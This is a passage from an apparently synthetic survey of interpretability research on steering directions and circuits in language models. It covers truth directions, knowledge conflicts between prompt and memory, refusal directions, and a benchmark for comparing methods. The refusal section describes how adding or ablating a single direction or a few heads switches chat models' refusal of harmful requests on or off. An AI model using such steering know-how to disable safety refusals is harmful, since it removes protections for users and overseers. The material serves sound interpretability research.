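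Ravfogel and colleagues doubt that large models use the same mechanism. A later component would also have to read the normalised activation and write the result back, because Marks and Tegmark found their direction in the residual stream itself. One prediction of the toy model does hold in Llama3-8B. The correct ending of a factual statement was about 4.6 times less likely after two false sentences than after two true ones, and steering towards truth tended to make it more likely again.

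Researchers have begun to narrow down which components write the truth direction. Across 14 mostly small models, Vicidomini found that attention blocks contributed more than MLPs at the layer where the direction best separates true statements from false ones, and that the MLP one layer later worked against it. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) identifies individual heads, but for false answers that a model gives rather than statements it reads. In six models, the 20 most important heads wrote in similar directions when the model lied and when it wrongly agreed with a user, with average cosine similarities between 0.43 and 0.81.

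The next experiments could follow those on sentiment and subject number. Researchers could project each head's output at the full stop onto the difference-in-means direction, then use path patching to find which later heads read that direction. They could also replace the projection at the full stop with its average and compare the damage with that from replacing the whole activation. Running both tests on affirmative and negated statements would show whether the same components write t_G in each case.

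## Context or memory: a direction that selects which source the model follows

A language model given the prompt "The capital of France is London. What is the capital of France?" can follow the prompt and answer "London", or rely on what it learned in training and answer "Paris". Researchers call this a knowledge conflict. It matters whenever a model works from documents, since a document may be more up to date than the training data or may be wrong.

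The sentiment and number directions each favour a fixed set of words, such as "good" or "are". A direction for knowledge conflicts would have to favour "London" after one prompt and "Madagascar" after another, so it would represent a choice between two sources, the context and the model's memory, rather than a particular answer.

In *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) looked for a signal that determines whether the model follows the prompt or its memory, and found a direction that can do so. The model may not need to represent this choice, because some components could write the memorised answer, others could write the answer from the prompt, and the larger total would win. Studies of attention heads mostly describe this kind of competition.

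### A head that favours the memorised answer

Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, paired each of 248 countries and territories with the capitals of the others. This gave 62,992 prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:". Pythia-1.4b answered with the city from the prompt in 26% of cases and the memorised capital in 43%. The memorised answer was more common for countries that appeared often in the training data, and in larger Pythia models.

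To find the heads involved, the researchers calculated each head's contribution to the logit difference between the two cities. In Pythia-1.4b, head 15.7 promoted the memorised city, and a head in layer 19 promoted the city in the prompt. When they then multiplied head 15.7's value vectors by −0.7, the model named the city from the prompt in 86.2% of cases and the memorised city in 4%.

This is a large effect for one head out of 384, but only part of it can come from the model switching from the memorised city to the one in the prompt. The share of answers from the prompt rose by 60 points, and the model had originally given the memorised answer in only 43% of cases, so at least 17 of those points must come from prompts where it had named neither city. The negative multiplier also reverses the head's output instead of just removing it, so the head then makes the memorised city less likely.

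Pushing the model towards memory was much harder. Amplifying head 15.7 raised the share of memorised answers only from 43% to 50%. Yu and colleagues suggest that changing attention alone may not be enough because MLPs store much of a model's factual knowledge.

They also decomposed the head's weight matrices to see which words it can promote most strongly, and many of these were geographical. The same intervention failed on CounterFact, a dataset of facts about many topics, where it made both the memorised answer and the one in the prompt less frequent. Head 15.7 therefore seems to supply geographical facts. Removing a head that supplies facts changes which answer the model gives, but this doesn't show that the head selects which source the model follows.

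### Heads that suppress the answer in the prompt

In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) built 10,000 prompts from CounterFact, of the form "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". They kept only facts that the model completes correctly without the false statement. When the prompt included the false statement, GPT-2 small preferred the false answer ("Google") in 96% of cases.

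The heads that contributed most to this preference include 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, the Name Movers that copy "Mary" in the indirect-object task. They therefore seem to be general copying heads that also handle this conflict.

Two other heads, 10.7 and 11.10, account for about 70% of the head contributions that favour the true answer. They attend mainly to "Google" rather than "iPhone", and they lower the logit of "Google" but do little to raise that of "Apple". McDougall and colleagues had earlier found that both heads suppress copying in general.

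When Ortu and colleagues ablated the two heads together, the share of true answers fell from 4.13% to 0.65%, so the model's rare true answers depend heavily on these heads. They also multiplied the two heads' attention weights from the last token to "Google" by five, which raised the share of true answers from 4% to 50%. In Pythia-6.9B, doing the same to three heads raised it from 30% to 50%.

The intervention removed both models' preference for the prompt without creating one for memory. It can also produce attention weights above one, which never occur naturally. The ablation is better evidence about the model's normal computation, although it concerns only a small share of the answers.

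Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, reproduced the original paper's main results in GPT-2 and Pythia-6.9B, but found much less specialised heads in the newer Llama 3.1 8B. *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering* (2025) reports that a model relies mostly on a small set of heads when it answers from the prompt, but needs more than 30 when it answers from memory. The two circuits share few heads or MLPs.

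A similar division appears when the conflicting information is an image. According to *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2025), a few heads in the upper layers of vision-language models resolve the conflict, with attention favouring the image and MLPs favouring what the model learned in training.

### A task with an explicit instruction

The prompts in these studies don't specify which source to follow, so the model's answer may only reflect which mechanism is stronger. Minder and colleagues added an instruction, either "Ignore the context" or "Only listen to the context", and left the rest of the prompt unchanged.

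The metric was pair accuracy, which counts a question only if the model answers correctly under both instructions, so a model that always follows the prompt scores zero. Most of the questions came from a set of false paragraphs covering 23 types of fact. One paragraph describes Tehran as the capital of Madagascar. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reached a pair accuracy of about 90% after fine-tuning on 2,048 examples, and about 88% with ten worked examples in the prompt and no fine-tuning.

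The researchers then searched the fine-tuned model for the layers where the instruction takes effect. They patched the outputs of attention blocks at the last token between runs with the two instructions. Testing every subset of the model's 32 layers would take billions of experiments, so they used a procedure whose cost grows only in proportion to the number of layers:

1. They patched layer 0, then layers 0 and 1, and so on, until the source prompt's answer became readable in the residual stream at some layer.
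2. They dropped layers from the start of this range for as long as the answer remained readable.
3. If later layers suppressed the answer again, they patched those too, until the source answer won at the output.

Patching layers 12 to 16 was enough to switch the model from context to memory or from memory to context. These layers could carry either the instruction about which source to use or the answer itself. When the researchers switched the model to following the context, the answer from the context stayed improbable until after layer 24. This suggests that layers 12 to 16 carry the instruction and that later layers fetch the answer.

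To find which layers carry each answer, Minder and colleagues kept the instruction fixed and changed the fact. Patching only the layers after 23 was enough to introduce the answer from the context. The memorised answer entered mainly through layers 13 to 18, along with layer 24. Patching either answer was ineffective without layer 24, so the researchers suggest that this layer loads one or the other depending on the instruction.

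### Setting the projection by hand

The researchers next used a version of DAS to find a direction d in the residual stream after layer 16, at the last token. They then removed the instruction and set the projection to a constant, 6 for context and −6 for memory, having chosen these values on separate validation examples. In the fine-tuned model, this gave a pair accuracy of 83%, compared with 95% when the prompt contained the instruction. (Elsewhere, the paper puts the accuracy with instructions at about 90%.)

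The constant is important evidence because a patch from another prompt might carry some information about the memorised answer, which begins to appear in roughly the same layers as the instruction. The constant is 6 for every question, so it can specify which source to use but not "Madagascar" or any other answer.

Minder and colleagues applied the same direction to other versions of Llama-3.1-8B. In the instruction-tuned model before their fine-tuning, it gave a pair accuracy of 73%, well above what that model achieved with written instructions. In the base model, with ten examples in the prompt, it worked even better than in the fine-tuned model. Without examples, the base model scored 0%, but it isn't trained to answer in this format. The direction worked less well in a fine-tuned copy of the base model, perhaps because that copy's weights differed most from those of the model in which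 they found the direction.

The transfer suggests that fine-tuning didn't create the direction. The direction transfers only within a model family, whose members share an origin and therefore roughly the same coordinates. The researchers had to fit new directions for Mistral 7B and Gemma-2 9B, and these transferred similarly within their own families. The number direction, by contrast, transferred between languages within the same model.

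There is weaker evidence that models use the direction themselves. On prompts with instructions, the models that did the task better also had more distinct projections for the two instructions, with a correlation of 0.908 across versions of Llama. This suggests that models that do the task well set the projection themselves. Patching the whole residual stream after layer 16 also switched the answer, so the direction differs from the MLP direction for name position, which had an effect only when patched by itself.

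But Minder and colleagues don't report what happens if the projection is held at its average while the model reads an instruction, or whether its natural value predicts the answer when there is no instruction. The direction could carry instructions about which source to use, while separate mechanisms compete when context and memory conflict without an instruction.

### Directions from ordinary conflicts

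Later work has looked for a direction without using instructions. In *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared questions preceded by a false passage with questions that had no passage. They subtracted the mean activation at the last token for questions with a passage from the mean for questions without one. Adding a multiple of this vector should push the model towards memory, and subtracting it should push the model towards the context. They chose the layer where the two means point in the most different directions.

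The table shows their results on NQ-Swap, a set of questions with altered passages. Each figure is the percentage of responses that contain only the desired answer. The JUICE method intervenes on attention heads.

| Model and desired source | No steering | Minder and colleagues' method | JUICE | Lou and colleagues' direction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B, memory | 33.7 | 53.5 | 53.4 | 56.8 |
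| Llama-3.1-8B, context | 49.4 | 52.3 | 54.5 | 55.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, memory | 46.5 | 50.8 | 53.3 | 54.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, context | 36.7 | 46.1 | 48.4 | 56.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B, memory | 32.8 | 58.6 | 78.4 | 80.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B, context | 52.6 | 60.7 | 66.9 | 65.4 |
| Mistral-7B, memory | 42.2 | 52.1 | 57.1 | 59.0 |
| Mistral-7B, context | 45.8 | 54.6 | 58.3 | 60.2 |

All three methods can steer the model towards either context or memory. In models other than Gemma, however, steering towards memory fails for at least 40% of answers, so none of the methods is reliable for this.

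It is also unclear what the vector represents. Only one of the two sets of prompts includes a passage, so the vector could partly represent the presence of a passage. Lou and colleagues tested this by deriving vectors from passages that agreed with the memorised answer or had nothing to do with the question. These vectors had cosine similarities of 0.875 to 0.899 with the original. When used to steer towards memory on four datasets, the vectors from irrelevant passages produced 48–82% of the original vector's improvement.

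Lou and colleagues conclude that the direction reflects more than a general sensitivity to context. That seems right, but a large part of the effect doesn't require a conflict between context and memory. Steering towards memory also reduced accuracy when the model was given no passage. On questions it had answered correctly every time, accuracy fell to between 80.8% and 98.0%, depending on the dataset, although a vector that only selected between sources should have made no difference.

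Directions transferred unevenly to other datasets. In Llama, a direction from NQ-Swap raised the share of memorised answers from 15.8% to 83.9% on one dataset but only from 35.7% to 38.9% on CounterFact. Steering towards context also helped on tasks that don't necessarily involve a conflict. It raised Llama's score from 62% to 82% on questions about deliberately altered documents, but by only about two points on a test of memory for long conversations.

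Prompt wording may explain some of this variation. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) repeated Yu and colleagues' study on 31 models and confirmed most of its trends, but found that rephrasing the question could change the probability of the memorised answer by up to 95 percentage points. A head or direction that controls the answer under one wording may therefore have much less effect under another.

### Whether the direction acts through the heads

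In Llama-3.1-8B, the order of the layers suggests that the direction acts before the heads that copy from the context. The direction is in the residual stream after layer 16, while the answer from the context can arrive entirely after layer 23. *REAL* (2025) gives some independent support for this location. It ranked the layers of Llama 3 8B by how well their activations distinguish the two behaviours, and the best for steering were layers 5 and 11 to 16. The order is less clear for the memorised answer, because the layers that bring it in overlap with those that bring in the instruction.

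The constant projection is another reason to expect that later heads are involved. The same change in the projection favours "London" after one prompt and "Madagascar" after another. If all the later layers responded linearly, raising the projection by δ would change the logits by the same amounts after every prompt. The effect must therefore pass through components that also respond to the rest of the prompt.

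Attention heads could do this by changing where they attend, as the Name Movers do in response to the name-position signal. Adding δd to the activation at the last token changes a head's attention score for an earlier position j by roughly

δ k_j·(W_Q d)

where k_j is the key at that position. If this value is positive at the word "Madagascar", the head attends to that word more and copies it. MLP neurons could also combine the direction with information about the answer, but Minder and colleagues found that MLPs at the last token play a limited part in bringing in the memorised answer. Patching all their outputs gave the source's answer a probability of at most 54%, compared with 86% for the attention outputs of just seven layers.

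None of these studies identifies the heads that read the direction. Minder and colleagues patched the combined output of each attention block, not individual heads. Yu and colleagues and Ortu and colleagues identified heads but didn't look for a direction, and they worked with GPT-2 and Pythia. Lou and colleagues compared directions with interventions on heads, but only to see which gave better control. They describe their direction as a useful control axis and say the complete mechanism may also involve heads and MLPs.

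*What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) comes closer to connecting components with a direction, though it studies a somewhat different task in which "memory" means an agent's stored notes. In an 8-billion-parameter model, the circuits for writing and reading notes share a group of late-layer components, and steering along a direction there shifts the model towards the answer in its notes. When the researchers replaced these components' activations with those from another prompt, the model never gave that prompt's answer. They conclude that the components carry information about how to use the supplied text, not the answer itself.

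None of these studies tested whether the direction works through particular heads when the context conflicts with what the model learned in training. Researchers could test this in Llama-3.1-8B by calculating k_j·(W_Q d) for every head after layer 16, where j is the position of the answer in the context. They could then set the projection onto d to 6 or −6 while keeping the outputs of the heads with the largest values unchanged. If the direction acts through those heads, most of its effect on the answer should disappear.

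## Refusal: which components carry the effect of a direction

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found a direction in the activations that largely governs whether chat models refuse harmful requests. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) traced which components carry the effect of such a direction to the output. They also held parts of the attention heads fixed while steering. No one has yet run this test for the choice between context and memory.

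Adding the steering vector to Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B or Qwen 3 8B makes the model more or less likely to refuse, depending on the vector's sign.

### Patching across a whole response

Most circuit studies compare two prompts and look at a single predicted token. A refusal takes many tokens, and steering leaves the prompt unchanged, so Cheng and colleagues instead compare two runs on the same text, one with the vector and one without:

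1. They let the steered model write a response and save the text.
2. At each token of the response, they give both versions of the model the prompt and the response up to that point, and record which token each would write next.
3. If the two choices differ, they calculate the logit difference between them. If the choices agree, they skip the token.
4. They estimate how much each connection between components contributes to the logit difference, and average over all the tokens and responses.

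Both versions have to process the same text. Otherwise they would soon generate different sentences, and differences between their activations could simply reflect the different words. The researchers repeated the procedure with responses from the unsteered model. In Gemma, the two versions disagreed at about 40,000 of 154,000 tokens.

Testing every connection separately would take too long, so they estimate the effects from gradients. For a connection from component u to component v,

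effect ≈ (output of u with steering − output of u without) · g

where g is the gradient of the logit difference with respect to v's input. Because the model isn't linear, g is an average over ten strengths of the vector, from weak to full.

The circuit consists of the connections with the highest scores, and all other connections are set to their unsteered values. The table shows how many connections it takes to recover 85% of the vector's effect.

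| Model | Connections from the steered layer onward | Connections needed | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 2B | 8,790 | 900 | 10% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 124,441 | 13,500 | 11% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 195,865 | 16,100 | 8% |

The connections outside the circuit recovered almost none of the effect by themselves. Cheng and colleagues call the circuits highly localized, which fairly describes the percentages, but the circuits still contain thousands of connections, far too many to inspect one by one. By comparison, one head and 18 neurons accounted for most of the behaviour for subject number in Pythia-1b.

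Faithfulness also has a different meaning here, because the baseline is the unsteered model instead of one with every component set to its average. A score of 85% means the circuit reproduces 85% of the difference the vector makes while the rest of the model runs as usual.

### Three vectors that use the same connections

Cheng and colleagues compared three kinds of vector in Gemma and Llama. The first is a difference in means. They trained the second to make desired responses more probable, and the third to make a desired response more probable than an undesired one to the same request. The cosine similarities between these vectors are only 0.10 to 0.42, or angles of 65 to 84 degrees.

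The circuits are much more alike than the vectors. About 90% or more of the connections in a smaller circuit for one vector were also in a larger circuit for another. A random tenth of all the connections would be expected to contain about 10% of them. The circuits are also interchangeable, since a circuit found with one vector recovered most of the effect of the other two. Random circuits of twice the size recovered less than 10%.

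Two vectors can have low cosine similarity and still have similar effects. For example, (1, 2, 0) and (1, 0, 3) have a cosine similarity of 0.14, but if later components read only the first coordinate, they receive the same input from both. In a real model, later components read almost every direction in the residual stream at least slightly, but the effects can still be similar if the parts that differ have little influence on refusal. Consistent with this, Cheng and colleagues set about 85% of the vectors' coordinates to zero in Gemma, and about 96% in Llama, and kept most of the effect. The remaining coordinates overlapped between the three vectors more than chance would predict.

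The three vectors aren't fully independent, which may make their circuits more alike. The researchers added them all at the same layer and trained the second and third partly on responses from a model steered with the first. Two vectors could also send different information through the same connections, because each connection carries a whole vector.

Even so, the result shows that a direction doesn't uniquely identify a mechanism. If two methods find directions that are far apart, as DAS and k-means did for sentiment in StableLM-3B, the angle alone doesn't show that the methods found different mechanisms. Finding the circuit also wouldn't show which direction best describes what the model represents.

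### What a fixed vector adds to an attention head

At position i, an attention head outputs W_O Σ_j A(i, j) v(j), where the weights A(i, j) add up to one. Suppose we add the same vector s to the residual stream at every position. If we ignore layer normalisation, each value vector v(j) becomes v(j) + W_V s, where W_V is the matrix that computes the values. The output is then

h(i) = W_O Σ_j A(i, j) v(j) + W_O W_V s

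The last term doesn't depend on where the head attends. A head that splits its attention 70–30 between two tokens picks up 0.7 W_V s + 0.3 W_V s = W_V s, and a 20–80 split gives the same result. Layer normalisation changes the term's length from text to text but not its direction. So each head turns the steering vector into a vector with its own fixed direction and adds that to the residual stream.

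The steering vector can also change the attention weights. With s added at both positions, the query–key score q(i)·k(j) becomes

(q(i) + W_Q s)·(k(j) + W_K s) = q(i)·k(j) + (W_Q s)·k(j) + q(i)·(W_K s) + (W_Q s)·(W_K s)

The last two terms are the same for every j, and adding the same amount to all the scores doesn't change the softmax. Only (W_Q s)·k(j) can move attention from one token to another. Part of the vector's effect on attention therefore cancels when it is added at every position. Layer normalisation and position encodings, which the formula leaves out, make the cancellation inexact.

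To find out which route matters, Cheng and colleagues ran the model without the vector at each step, saved the attention weights, and used them in the steered run. They did the same with the value vectors. They also ran two narrower tests. In one they removed only the fixed term, and in the other only the vector's direct contribution to the MLPs' input. The table shows how many percentage points each intervention took off the share of responses that showed the intended behaviour, averaged over steering towards and away from refusal.

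| What they blocked | Gemma | Llama | Qwen | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Changes in attention scores | 4.5 | 13.0 | 9.0 | 8.83 |
| Changes in value vectors | 65.5 | 78.0 | 48.5 | 64.00 |
| Only the fixed term | 47.5 | 62.0 | 31.5 | 47.00 |
| Only the direct input to MLPs | 26.0 | 63.0 | 46.5 | 45.17 |

The paper reports 8.83% and 64% as average losses of performance. The vector originally changed the outcome for about 89% of requests, so freezing the attention scores removed about 10% of its effect and freezing the value vectors removed about 72%. Removing the fixed term alone caused a loss nearly three quarters as large as freezing the value vectors did. The losses from different tests can't be added together, because what a head writes can also affect the output through a later MLP.

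A fixed term is well suited to producing refusals because they tend to begin with the same few phrases whatever the request. It can't be enough to control whether a model answers from context or from memory, because which answer to favour depends on the prompt.

Cheng and colleagues also checked which words the fixed terms make more likely. In Gemma, these include "prohibition", "never" and "integrity". One head makes words for forbidding more likely under all three vectors, while some other heads do something similar under only two. In two cases, the steering vector matched no meaningful words, but the heads' fixed terms did. The researchers chose these examples from each head's top 20 words, so the examples illustrate what some heads write but don't measure how consistently they write it.

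About half of the most important connections in the circuits lead into MLPs, not attention heads. The study doesn't examine what those MLPs do with the vector, so a large part of the mechanism remains unexplained.

### Steering that acts through attention scores

Other forms of steering depend on attention scores. *Don't Lose Focus* (Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) studies a method that adds a vector r to a head's queries instead of to the residual stream. This changes the score for position j in proportion to r·k(j) but leaves the head's value vectors unchanged, so the vector can work only by changing where the head attends.

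In a test of truthfulness, Luo and colleagues removed from r the directions along which the keys vary most. Removing directions that cover 20% of the keys' variance eliminated most of the steering effect. They argue that the change in attention also explains why steering made the model worse at unrelated tasks. In texts of about 250 tokens, heads normally give 80% of their attention to fewer than 30 tokens, and steering drew attention away from those tokens.

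When a vector is added to the residual stream at only one token, it can work through both routes. The change in that token's key no longer cancels, because the other keys stay the same. *One Token Can Be Enough* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) proves that, under certain conditions, changing one token this way has the same effect on a head's output as adding a token to the prompt. Suppose the last token has a relative attention weight of 1 and a value vector v₁, and an extra token would have a weight of 3 and a value vector v₂. To produce the same output without the extra token, the last token needs a weight of 4 and a value of (v₁ + 3v₂)/4. The added vector therefore has to change both the key, which affects the weight, and the value. The proof covers attention within one layer, with everything else held fixed, and the match can get worse as the query changes.

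Cheng and colleagues added the vector at every position, which partly explains why attention scores played a small role in their experiments. Attention scores may still matter for steering in general, or for how a model comes to refuse without steering.

### How models refuse without an added vector

The circuit that carries the effect of an added vector may differ from the one that determines whether the model refuses in an ordinary run. Without steering, the model has to identify the request as one to refuse. Cheng and colleagues' circuits can't include the first part of this computation, because they contain only connections from the steered layer onward, and everything earlier is identical in the steered and unsteered runs. *C-ΔΘ* (2026), a paper on editing a model's weights to change what it refuses, used a similar gradient method on Llama 3.1 8B and reports that the MLP outputs most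 important for refusal were mostly in the early layers and the last one, with few in the middle. The two studies used different versions of Llama, but a steering experiment that starts in the middle of a network would miss those early MLPs.

Chu, Sun and Weng (2026), in *From Detection to Refusal*, looked for a path from detecting harm to refusing. They used pairs of requests in which changing one word makes a harmful request harmless. They defined detection heads as attention heads that attend more to that word in the harmful version, and refusal heads as those whose output during the response lies furthest along a refusal direction. Then they swapped only the detection heads' outputs between the harmful and harmless runs and measured the refusal heads' output along the refusal direction.

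In five of six models, replacing the detection heads' outputs in the harmful run with those from the neutral run closed 20–35% of the gap between the runs, and the opposite swap closed 39–71%. In the sixth model, Llama 3, the figures were 0.7% and 18.2%. So in most of these models, the refusal heads' output depends partly on the detection heads, which respond to the harmful word. Detection heads are defined by a change in where they attend, and an added vector can bypass this step.

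Chu and colleagues measured the projection onto the refusal direction, not whether the model refused. They also calculated that direction from activations averaged over whole responses, so it may partly reflect the wording of a refusal the model is already writing.

Other evidence suggests that many components contribute to the decision. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, measured which components write the refusal signal in OLMo-3-7B during ordinary runs. The most important head accounts for 11.7% of the heads' contribution, the top ten for 45%, and the top 67 for 80%. MLPs write 38% of the signal at the position where the model commits to a reply. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) reports a search for single heads that could reverse a decision. Patching the most effective ones turned a refusal of a harmless request into an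 answer in only 3 of 49 cases, and none of the 15 heads tested changed any of 10 refusals of harmful requests. These results fit a distributed decision, but patching one head at a time can also miss a small group of heads that share a signal, like the S-Inhibition heads in the indirect-object task.

Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, show for other tasks that steering can produce the right output without recreating the model's natural activation. They steered Qwen to put verbs into the past tense and Llama to translate from English to Spanish. Replacing the activation at the chosen layer with the one the model produces when it does the task by itself gave less than 2% of the improvement from patching all the remaining layers. The steering vectors gave 54% of that improvement in Qwen and 82% in Llama, but they were 77 and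 26 times as long as the natural change in the activation. At natural length, they had little effect.

Shih and colleagues chose settings in which steering worked well, so they show that such a mismatch can happen but don't measure how often it does. Refusal vectors can be closer to natural size, and steering with them may then resemble the ordinary computation more closely. Researchers could test this by tracing a circuit from ordinary requests that a model refuses or accepts, and counting how many of that circuit's later connections also appear in the steering circuit for the same model.

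### Harmfulness and the number of refusal directions

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found evidence in two Llama models and a Qwen model that a model can represent a request as harmful without refusing it, or refuse one that it represents as harmless. A chat model's prompt has a few fixed tokens after the user's request to mark its end. Activations at the last token of the request mostly group by whether the request is harmful, even when the model complies with a harmful request or refuses a harmless one. Activations at the last fixed token group by whether the model refuses.

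Zhao and colleagues derived one direction from each position. Adding either direction can make the model refuse, so refusals alone don't distinguish the two. They therefore also asked the model whether the request could cause harm. For a harmless request such as "how to kill the lights in my room?", the answer should be "No". Steering along the harmfulness direction tended to change the answer to "Yes", while steering along the refusal direction still gave "No". The harmfulness direction seems to change how the model judges the request, while the refusal direction seems to produce a negative reply without changing that judgment.

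This test works better in some models than in others. Reblitz-Richardson found that steering along a harmfulness direction reversed 33% of answers in Qwen2.5-14B. In Llama-3.1-8B, steering reversed 23% in an initial run, but none in a repeat that used vectors of matched length and included a random direction for comparison.

Refusal may also involve more than one direction. According to *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), the directions for 11 categories of refusal typically have cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs are close to perpendicular. But steering along any of them produces much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. The paper attributes this to a core of features that all the categories share, with other features affecting the style of a refusal. This fits the finding that quite different vectors can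 act through the same circuit.

Two perpendicular directions can still affect each other, because later layers may convert a change along one into a change along the other. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) therefore searched for directions that affect refusal but barely change each other's projections when ablated. It found several whose effect was clearly greater than that of a random vector, although this effect weakened as more directions were added to the set.

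Wollschläger and colleagues conclude that refusal depends on several independent mechanisms, which goes further than their evidence. They optimised the directions for their effect on the output, and such a search can find pathways that are inactive on ordinary inputs. Directions that don't affect each other could also act through the same later components. Tracing a circuit for each direction would show whether the mechanisms are separate.

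## Comparing searches for directions with searches for circuits

Cheng and colleagues studied vectors and circuits in the same models, so they could show that very different refusal vectors act through the same connections. Most researchers look for only one of the two and test their method on their own task, which makes the methods hard to compare. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) therefore built the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*), which has one track for methods that find circuits and another for methods that find a variable inside the activations.

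Both tracks use the sentences about Mary and John, arithmetic with one- and two-digit numbers, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions. The variable track also has questions about the country, continent and language of a city. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B.

### How the benchmark scores circuits

The benchmark measures faithfulness at a range of circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections up to all of them. If f(k) is the faithfulness of a circuit that contains a share k of the connections, the two scores are

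performance ratio = ∫₀¹ f(k) dk

distance = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(k)| dk

A high performance ratio means the circuits do the task well, and a distance of zero means they match the full model at every size. The scores can disagree because models contain components that work against the right answer, such as five of the neurons in Pythia-1b's agreement circuit. Leaving these components out can raise a circuit's faithfulness above 100%, which improves the performance ratio but takes the circuit further from the full model's behavior.

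On the sentences about Mary and John, random circuits had a distance of about 0.7. The best method overall, which estimates each connection's importance from gradients, had distances of 0.01 to 0.04 across the four models. But a faithful circuit may still contain the wrong connections. Mueller and colleagues also trained a model to solve this task with a known circuit, and the same method distinguished that circuit's connections from the rest with an AUROC of only 0.71, where 0.5 is chance.

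### How the benchmark scores variables

To score a variable, the researchers write down an algorithm that the model might follow. For the multiple-choice questions, the algorithm finds the position of the right answer and then looks up the letter at that position. Suppose one question has options A to D and the right answer is D, while the right answer to another question is the second option, labelled Q. The researchers copy part of the activation from the run with Q into the run with D. If that part holds the position, the model should answer B, but if it holds the letter, the model should answer Q. The score is the interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps that give the predicted answer.

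Mueller and colleagues compared DAS with methods that select from a ready-made list: the activation's individual coordinates (which they call neurons), its principal components, or the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE is a small network trained without labels to express each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. The table shows percent accuracy averaged over layers, with the best layer's accuracy in brackets.

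| Variable and model | DAS | Coordinates | Principal components | SAE features | Whole activation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer position, Gemma | 77 (93) | 63 (84) | 52 (81) | 51 (65) | 44 (77) |
| Answer position, Llama | 77 (91) | 66 (73) | 53 (74) | 58 (65) | 46 (68) |
| Answer letter, Llama | 94 (100) | 86 (100) | 65 (99) | 80 (99) | 77 (100) |
| City's continent, Llama | 75 (83) | 68 (80) | 62 (74) | 64 (72) | 53 (62) |
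| Carrying the one, Gemma | 31 (35) | 33 (43) | 32 (44) | 32 (44) | 29 (35) |
| Carrying the one, Llama | 54 (65) | 47 (58) | 37 (56) | 38 (55) | 35 (45) |

DAS has the highest average in every row except carrying in Gemma, where no method beats chance. It has an advantage because it builds its directions from the answers the model should give, while the other methods can only choose among existing directions. SAE features do no better than plain coordinates, which is surprising because researchers developed SAEs to find meaningful directions. But the plain-coordinate method could select many coordinates at once, so its score doesn't mean that any single coordinate stands for a concept.

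The accuracies measure how well a direction controls the model's behavior. A direction could score well by acting through a pathway that is normally inactive, and the benchmark doesn't test for this separately.

Mueller and colleagues combined the two kinds of search in one experiment. They took the four S-Inhibition heads from Wang and colleagues' circuit and looked inside them for two variables, the position of the repeated name and the name itself. When they assigned whole heads to variables, the best split gave position to heads 7.3, 7.9 and 8.6 and the name to 8.10. Directions that DAS found within the heads predicted the effect on the logit difference better, with a mean squared error of 2.20 for position and 2.08 for the name, compared with 2.45 and 2.82 for whole heads. The circuit narrowed the search to four heads, and DAS then separated two signals that a diagram of heads would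 have left mixed.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of a later competition on the benchmark. Circuit searches improved when teams averaged the scores of several methods, or discarded connections whose effect changed sign from one sample of prompts to another. To search for variables, one team added non-linear functions to DAS. In Llama, this raised the average accuracy from 75% to 84% for a city's continent and from 58% to 70% for its country, but it didn't help with carrying. Arad and colleagues warn that a flexible enough method can find variables that the model doesn't contain.

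### Circuits whose nodes are directions

Instead of looking for a direction inside a known circuit, researchers can build the circuit out of directions from the start. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, did this in Pythia-70M. They trained SAEs on the attention outputs, the MLP outputs and the residual stream, and wrote each activation as

x = f₁(x) v₁ + f₂(x) v₂ + … + b + ε(x)

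Each feature vᵢ is a unit vector, and its strength fᵢ(x) is zero on most inputs. The vector b is constant, and ε(x) is the part of the activation that the SAE does not reproduce, which accounts for between 1% and 15% of the variance. There are 64 times as many features as dimensions.

The nodes of the circuit are the features and error terms at each token position. To find the nodes that matter for subject number, Marks and colleagues ran the model on "The teacher" and "The teachers". They used gradients, much as Cheng and colleagues did for refusal, to estimate how the preference between "is" and "are" would change if each feature took its value from the other prompt. They kept the nodes with the largest effects and then estimated the connections between them in a similar way.

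Fewer than 100 nodes explained most of the model's performance, whereas explaining half took about 1,500 neurons. This comparison favors the features, because an error term is a whole vector and can carry a lot of information. Removing the error terms in the residual stream badly hurt performance. Circuits can also have far fewer neurons than this, as in Yao and colleagues' circuit in Pythia-1b, which has only 18. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) claims that language model circuits in general are sparse in neurons.

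Marks and colleagues examined a circuit of 86 nodes to see what algorithm its features carry out on sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", where the next word is the verb for "athlete". Some features detect the subject's number and directly promote matching verbs. Others detect the start of the relative clause and help move the subject's number to the end of the clause. The circuit is small enough to read, but its faithfulness is only 21%, so most of the behaviour comes from outside it.

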